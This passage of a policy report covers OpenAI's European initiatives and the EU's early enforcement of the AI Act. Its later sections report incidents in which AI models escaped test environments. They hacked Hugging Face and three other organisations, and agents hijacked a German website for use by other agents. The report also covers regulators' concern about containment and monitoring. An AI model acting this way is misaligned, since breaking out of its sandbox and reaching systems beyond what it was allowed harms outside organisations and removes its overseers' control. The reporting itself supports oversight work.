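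- **Spain:** the partners are Telefónica, ACS, Santander, Multiverse Computing, the state technology company SETT and the Catalan government, as listed in Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026).
- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda plan linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, as Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported.

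Nscale's former partnership with OpenAI at Narvik does not show that OpenAI has a part in the Nordic-Baltic bid. The consortia's membership lists also do not show whether OpenAI has offered to be a customer of any of them. OpenAI's January 2026 Blueprint calls for the EU to build gigafactories quickly and use them well, but does not mention OpenAI's own expressions of interest.

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November the organisers extended it again for one of the tender's two lots, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit money. The other lot kept the 3 December deadline, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial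 Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

Under the original timetable in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the organisers would choose winners in early 2027 and the sites would start work within 18 months. At least part of the selection will probably be delayed, because bids for one lot can arrive until February. OpenAI could still join a consortium in that lot before the deadline, or become a customer after the winners are known.

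### ChatGPT Edu in schools

The schools offer has produced a service people can use, partly because Estonia had agreed to it before July 2025 and partly because ChatGPT Edu is a software subscription that needs no new data centre. According to the Blueprint, about 20,000 Estonian secondary school students and 3,000 teachers gained access to it from September 2025 through AI Leap, a national programme. Teachers also received training.

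These are OpenAI's own figures, and they count people with access. They do not measure how often students used ChatGPT, what they used it for or whether they learned more. The Blueprint cites no evaluation of the programme.

OpenAI had offered to bring ChatGPT Edu to more countries. Greece is the clearest case, but its programme is a pilot in selected upper-secondary schools that focuses on teacher training, and OpenAI does not give the number of students. OpenAI also listed Ireland and Slovakia among its partners in education, start-ups and skills, without saying whether either had put ChatGPT into schools.

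OpenAI now lets customers of ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, keep their data in the EU, both in storage and while the model processes a prompt. This matters for schools and public bodies, which often have to account for where personal data goes.

OpenAI's Blueprint recommends that countries adopt national frameworks for AI in education, covering access, teacher training and the curriculum. OpenAI is also piloting certificates in AI skills, including ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers, with universities, employers and public-sector partners. A country that follows this advice also becomes a better market for ChatGPT Edu, though its schools may well need all of this.

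### Partnerships with governments

OpenAI uses the word "partnership" for different kinds of arrangements. Its agreement with the British government is a memorandum of understanding, which usually states intentions without creating enforceable duties. In Estonia it supplies a product to schools, and in Germany its named partners are companies.

OpenAI for Germany is a project with the German software company SAP and its cloud subsidiary, Delos. It aims to let German public bodies use OpenAI's models on a large scale in what the Blueprint calls "trusted, locally governed environments". OpenAI calls the project a sovereign infrastructure initiative and mentions significant investment in computing within Germany, but the Blueprint does not specify the amount or who is paying. The main product is access to software, which public bodies still have to choose to buy, because the agreement between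 the three suppliers does not oblige the German government to do so.

The German model is important to OpenAI's plans for the rest of Europe. In the Blueprint, OpenAI asks the EU to define "sovereign-compatible operating models", with clear specifications for governance and operational controls. OpenAI could then offer similar arrangements in other countries without negotiating the meaning of sovereignty each time, and governments could compare suppliers against the same requirements.

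Less information is available on the other agreements. OpenAI says that in Greece it is running the schools pilot and helping to retain skilled workers and support start-ups in priority sectors. It describes its work in Ireland and Slovakia only in general terms. The Blueprint gives no prices or contract lengths for any of OpenAI's government partnerships, so readers cannot tell from it which ones create firm obligations.

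The Blueprint is more specific about business customers. Deutsche Telekom has a multi-year collaboration with OpenAI and is introducing ChatGPT Enterprise across the company. BBVA, Booking.com, Scania and Lundbeck also use OpenAI's tools. OpenAI could have pursued these ordinary business deals without OpenAI for Countries.

In January 2026, OpenAI renamed its government work in the region "OpenAI for Europe." It promised to work with more governments that year and to add projects in health, disaster response, cybersecurity and skills. It also said it was hiring public-sector and national-security experts in Europe.

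### Start-up funds

The national start-up funds have made the least visible progress of the offers. Neither the Blueprint nor the accompanying January 2026 post mentions a fund. They refer to start-up partnerships and plans for accelerators, which usually give young companies advice and contacts, and sometimes a little money.

A government could have set up a fund that neither document mentions, but this is unlikely because both list what OpenAI had done in Europe. The only sum of its own money that OpenAI names in them is €500,000 in grants for research and non-profit groups working on young people's safety and wellbeing. The grants cover Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and are not for start-ups.

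### The hackathon and training for small firms

OpenAI held a policy hackathon almost exactly as it had promised, in Brussels around the end of September 2025. It published the results on 6 October with Allied for Startups, an advocacy group. The 65 participants included representatives of EU institutions, national governments, large companies and start-ups. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating AI adoption in Europe* (2025), they produced 20 proposals, including a network of "AI champions" to help smaller firms, a shared AI hub for public bodies and a plan for "relentless harmonisation" of rules across the single market.

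The proposals had a chance of being noticed because the Commission was about to publish its own strategy for AI adoption. OpenAI also used them in its lobbying. Three months later, OpenAI's Blueprint recommended the hackathon's idea of a personal training account for workers. It also called for a year-long effort to align definitions and thresholds across EU digital laws.

The Blueprint's main argument is that Europe has a "capability overhang", a gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. OpenAI measured this by how much reasoning ChatGPT did for the typical Plus subscriber. On that measure, the EU was 17 percent above the rest of the world, although nine member states fell below the global average and the highest-ranking country was about 40 percent above the lowest.

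This is weak evidence of a European problem, because most member states did better than average and the measure leaves out free users, business accounts and everyone who uses another company's AI. OpenAI also cites stronger evidence from Eurostat. In 2025, 55 percent of large EU companies used AI, compared with about 17 percent of small ones.

OpenAI responded to that gap with the SME AI Accelerator, a programme of free online and in-person courses supported by Booking.com. It aims to reach 20,000 small and medium-sized firms in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Ireland and the UK. The target includes British firms, so the EU total would be lower. OpenAI also recommends that governments give small firms and non-profits vouchers for AI tools and training. Some of that public money would probably go to OpenAI and its competitors.

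### The offers in December 2026

| Offer | What OpenAI committed to | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre in Norway, announced separately from the five offers | Interest in buying capacity; no contract with Nscale | Under construction, with Microsoft as a tenant; OpenAI plans to use capacity through Microsoft |
| AI gigafactories | Non-binding expressions of interest | One lot open until February 2027; OpenAI not a named member of the French, Spanish or Nordic-Baltic bids |
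| ChatGPT Edu | Software for schools in Estonia, then more countries | Available to about 20,000 Estonian students; pilot in Greece |
| Government partnerships | Software project with SAP and Delos in Germany; looser descriptions of work in Greece, Ireland and Slovakia | Continued under OpenAI for Europe; prices and contract lengths not in the Blueprint |
| Start-up funds | Interest in helping to raise them | No fund mentioned in January 2026; accelerators planned |
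| Hackathon on AI uptake | One event in Brussels | Completed in autumn 2025, with 20 proposals |
| Training for small firms, added in January 2026 | Free courses for 20,000 firms | Launched for six countries, including the UK |

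## How European officials responded

European officials urged AI companies to sign the Code in July 2025, but none appears to have responded publicly to OpenAI pairing its signature with investment. They commented much more on OpenAI a year later, after its models broke into another company's systems during a test.

### The Commission and Parliament in July 2025

When the Code came out on 10 July, a day before OpenAI's post, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, invited every provider of general-purpose AI models to sign it. She promised them "a clear, collaborative route to compliance" (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, cited OpenAI and Mistral as evidence that companies would sign. The Commission needed such examples because the Code was voluntary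 and CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, was already calling it too prescriptive.

Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, the two members of the European Parliament who co-chaired its working group on putting the AI Act into effect, also called on all providers to sign. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025), they warned that signing should lead to tangible changes in practice and not remain symbolic, and said much would depend on how well the AI Office monitored the signatories. Benifei added that providers had won important concessions in the drafting, so they had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

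The same two MEPs and three colleagues complained that the Commission had allowed the late removal of public transparency measures from the Code and weaker provisions on risk assessment. They asked why it had not consulted Parliament about such significant changes when most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. This supports the campaign groups' complaint that model providers had privileged access, though the MEPs, as Andrews quotes them, were complaining about providers in general, not OpenAI in particular.

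All these officials treated the Code as a way to comply with the AI Act. In its post, OpenAI had urged the AI Board to treat the Code and the AI Continent Action Plan as parts of one broader strategy. Three weeks later, the Board and the Commission judged the Code adequate, but their decision covered only its text, and neither seems to have taken a public position on the rest of the post.

### Objections from Washington

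Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only one chapter, which is hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's charge that Brussels was forcing American companies to sign. Bertuzzi reported that charge on the day the first list of signatories came out. The Commission did put some pressure on companies by warning that those outside the Code would face closer scrutiny, but the Act bound them whether or not they signed.

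The dispute intensified as the Commission prepared to enforce the Act. In July 2026, it announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on the largest online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A fine for OpenAI could well provoke a similar reaction.

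Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). She argued that good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, EU officials hoped a weaker Trump would make such an agreement easier to reach, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

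### Partnerships and digital sovereignty

National governments have shown support for OpenAI mainly by making agreements with it, such as those for school programmes in Estonia and Greece. EU policymakers are more wary of American suppliers, as the control rules in the gigafactory tender show.

These positions are partly compatible. A government can cancel a school subscription fairly easily, but replacing the computing infrastructure that many public services depend on would be slow and expensive. The positions conflict more in a project like OpenAI for Germany, which is meant for public bodies.

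EU commissioners have also described sovereignty in terms that leave room for foreign suppliers. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for democracy and justice, said in May 2026 that "our digital sovereignty ultimately rests on our democratic sovereignty", and that how the EU governs AI will shape its geopolitical position (Law Society of Ireland's *‘When data moves, privacy rights travel with it’* (2026)). On that view, Europe's ability to make companies follow its rules matters most. In an October debate at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body representing employers, workers and other groups, Virkkunen said that technological sovereignty must "put people at its heart". Participants stressed better jobs and working conditions, according to EESC's *European Commission’s Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen* (2026).

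OpenAI addresses worries about dependence by storing data in Europe and letting local partners run the service. This affects where the data goes and who can see it, but OpenAI could still change or withdraw a model, and the US government could still restrict exports. Defenders of the deals can reply that schools and public offices could end up with worse tools if they did without American models.

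The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, experienced this dependence in 2026, when it had to wait months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May, 30 MEPs from six political groups warned Virkkunen that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for such tools. ENISA got access to Mythos only in September, more than three months after Anthropic had agreed to it in principle, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

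OpenAI moved faster. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that in May the company was already discussing access to a new model with cyber capabilities. George Osborne, a former British chancellor whom OpenAI had hired to run OpenAI for Countries, led the talks for the company. ENISA then received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. This helped the EU and let OpenAI present itself as the more cooperative American supplier, but ENISA still had to wait for each company's consent.

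Virkkunen expected the AI Office to be in a stronger position once it gained its full powers in August. From then, she said, information requests and, where necessary, "access to models will become mandatory" (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU simplified the AI Act, as OpenAI had asked, though the main changes did not affect OpenAI's duties as a model provider. In September 2025, Virkkunen still opposed delaying the Act, while the Commission was considering a pause. She had warned earlier that delays could undermine legal certainty (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). But in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws.

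The high-risk rules had been due to apply from August 2026. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must assess how those systems affect people's fundamental rights, and this duty now starts on 2 December 2027, as Uuk noted. The Commission is preparing a standard template for the assessment and plans to turn the template into an automated tool. In a document in the register of the Council of the EU, the Commission also promises guidance on classifying high-risk systems, reporting serious incidents and applying the AI Act alongside other EU laws.

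The changes help some of the smaller companies that OpenAI had mentioned, and indirectly help OpenAI by giving its customers more time to meet the high-risk rules. But the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission began enforcing them on schedule. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* also lists the centralisation of general-purpose AI enforcement in the AI Office. OpenAI will therefore deal mainly with one specialist regulator, which is simpler but not necessarily more lenient.

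OpenAI probably deserves little credit for the Omnibus. The Commission was already planning to cut red tape before OpenAI's post, and European companies had asked for a longer delay than they got. OpenAI had also asked for long-term certainty for investors, and moving a deadline less than a year before it was due does not obviously provide that.

### Enforcement powers and the first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a company to reduce risks. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini. The 3 percent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, including OpenAI.

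The AI Office had 145 staff when the powers took effect, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed another 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. In May, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had described the office as significantly short of resources. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, told Soares that the office should therefore focus on the few providers with the most capable models. She thought the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". A Commission official said that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

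The Commission used its new powers within weeks. By 9 September, Virkkunen had confirmed that it had sent selected developers of the most advanced models requests for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. The lack of a request therefore did not show that the Commission was satisfied with a company's safety practices or was ignoring the company.

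Virkkunen gave more detail on 9 October, in remarks to the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts set up under the AI Act. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one subject was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". External evaluation could be awkward for OpenAI, whose public framework says only that it "may" seek outside experts' input.

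### The Hugging Face incident and the planned investigation

The AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents involving their models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. Anthropic said one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

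The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face incident with "silence". But the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The European Commission's notice, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists AI acting outside human control among the risks that the rules address.

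In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on a separate case. OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. This case had a clear connection with Europe, whereas Hugging Face is an American company.

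OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their summer incidents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. The Commission also called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss losses of control and the difficulty of monitoring new models, according to its *AI Scientific Panel*.

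In her Dublin speech, Virkkunen said that hacking and so-called rogue AI undermined trust in the technology, but she did not name either company (The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026)). By November she was warning that incidents like the one at Hugging Face were often international and likely to recur.

The Commission also asked both companies for more information. According to a spokesperson Uuk cites, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

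Some critics wanted the Commission to go further. In an open letter to EU leaders, three non-profit groups, two MEPs and several researchers called for it to use its full range of powers, from evaluating models to fining companies and removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies told it, because the strictest duties rely on the companies' own declarations. This criticism is fair, since a request for information only produces another declaration unless the AI Office can test the answers.

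On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter said it could open them that month or wait until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the Commission's response that it had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing the replies" from both companies. By 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, and opening one would not mean it had found a breach.

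### Whether the research exemption applies

The AI Act does not cover research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers who doubt that the Commission can act argue the incidents happened during this kind of testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and defines it as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape from a closed test does not fit that definition well, even though OpenAI's models reached a real company's systems.

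The Commission has a better argument based on the duties of providers of models with systemic risk, who must assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. The reference to development would mean little if the exemption covered everything a company did before release. OpenAI could answer that this duty begins only once a model is on the market. The exemption would also be much harder to invoke for any model that OpenAI had already released.

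Risto Uuk, who writes the AI Act newsletter and heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Another expert said that the risk arises when the technology becomes available, not when a company releases it to the public. Both make a good case for regulating such tests, because a broad exemption would give companies the most freedom with their newest and least understood models. But the case that the law should cover these tests is stronger than the case that it already does, and the EU's courts may eventually have to decide whether it does.

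### What the signature changes for OpenAI

Signing the Code has not protected OpenAI from scrutiny, since both companies facing a possible investigation are signatories. Signing also does not override the Act's research exemption. If the Act does not cover the test, breaking a promise in the Code would not by itself justify a fine.

If the Act covers the test, OpenAI's signature makes its conduct easier to judge, because the AI Office can compare that conduct with the Code's specific rules on risk checks during development and on incident reports, and with OpenAI's own unredacted framework. For a company that had not signed, the Office would first have to establish what the Act's more general duties required.

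The signature could also affect the size of a fine, because the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the Code when setting the amount. OpenAI would have a stronger case for a reduction if it could show that it had followed the Code before and after the incident.
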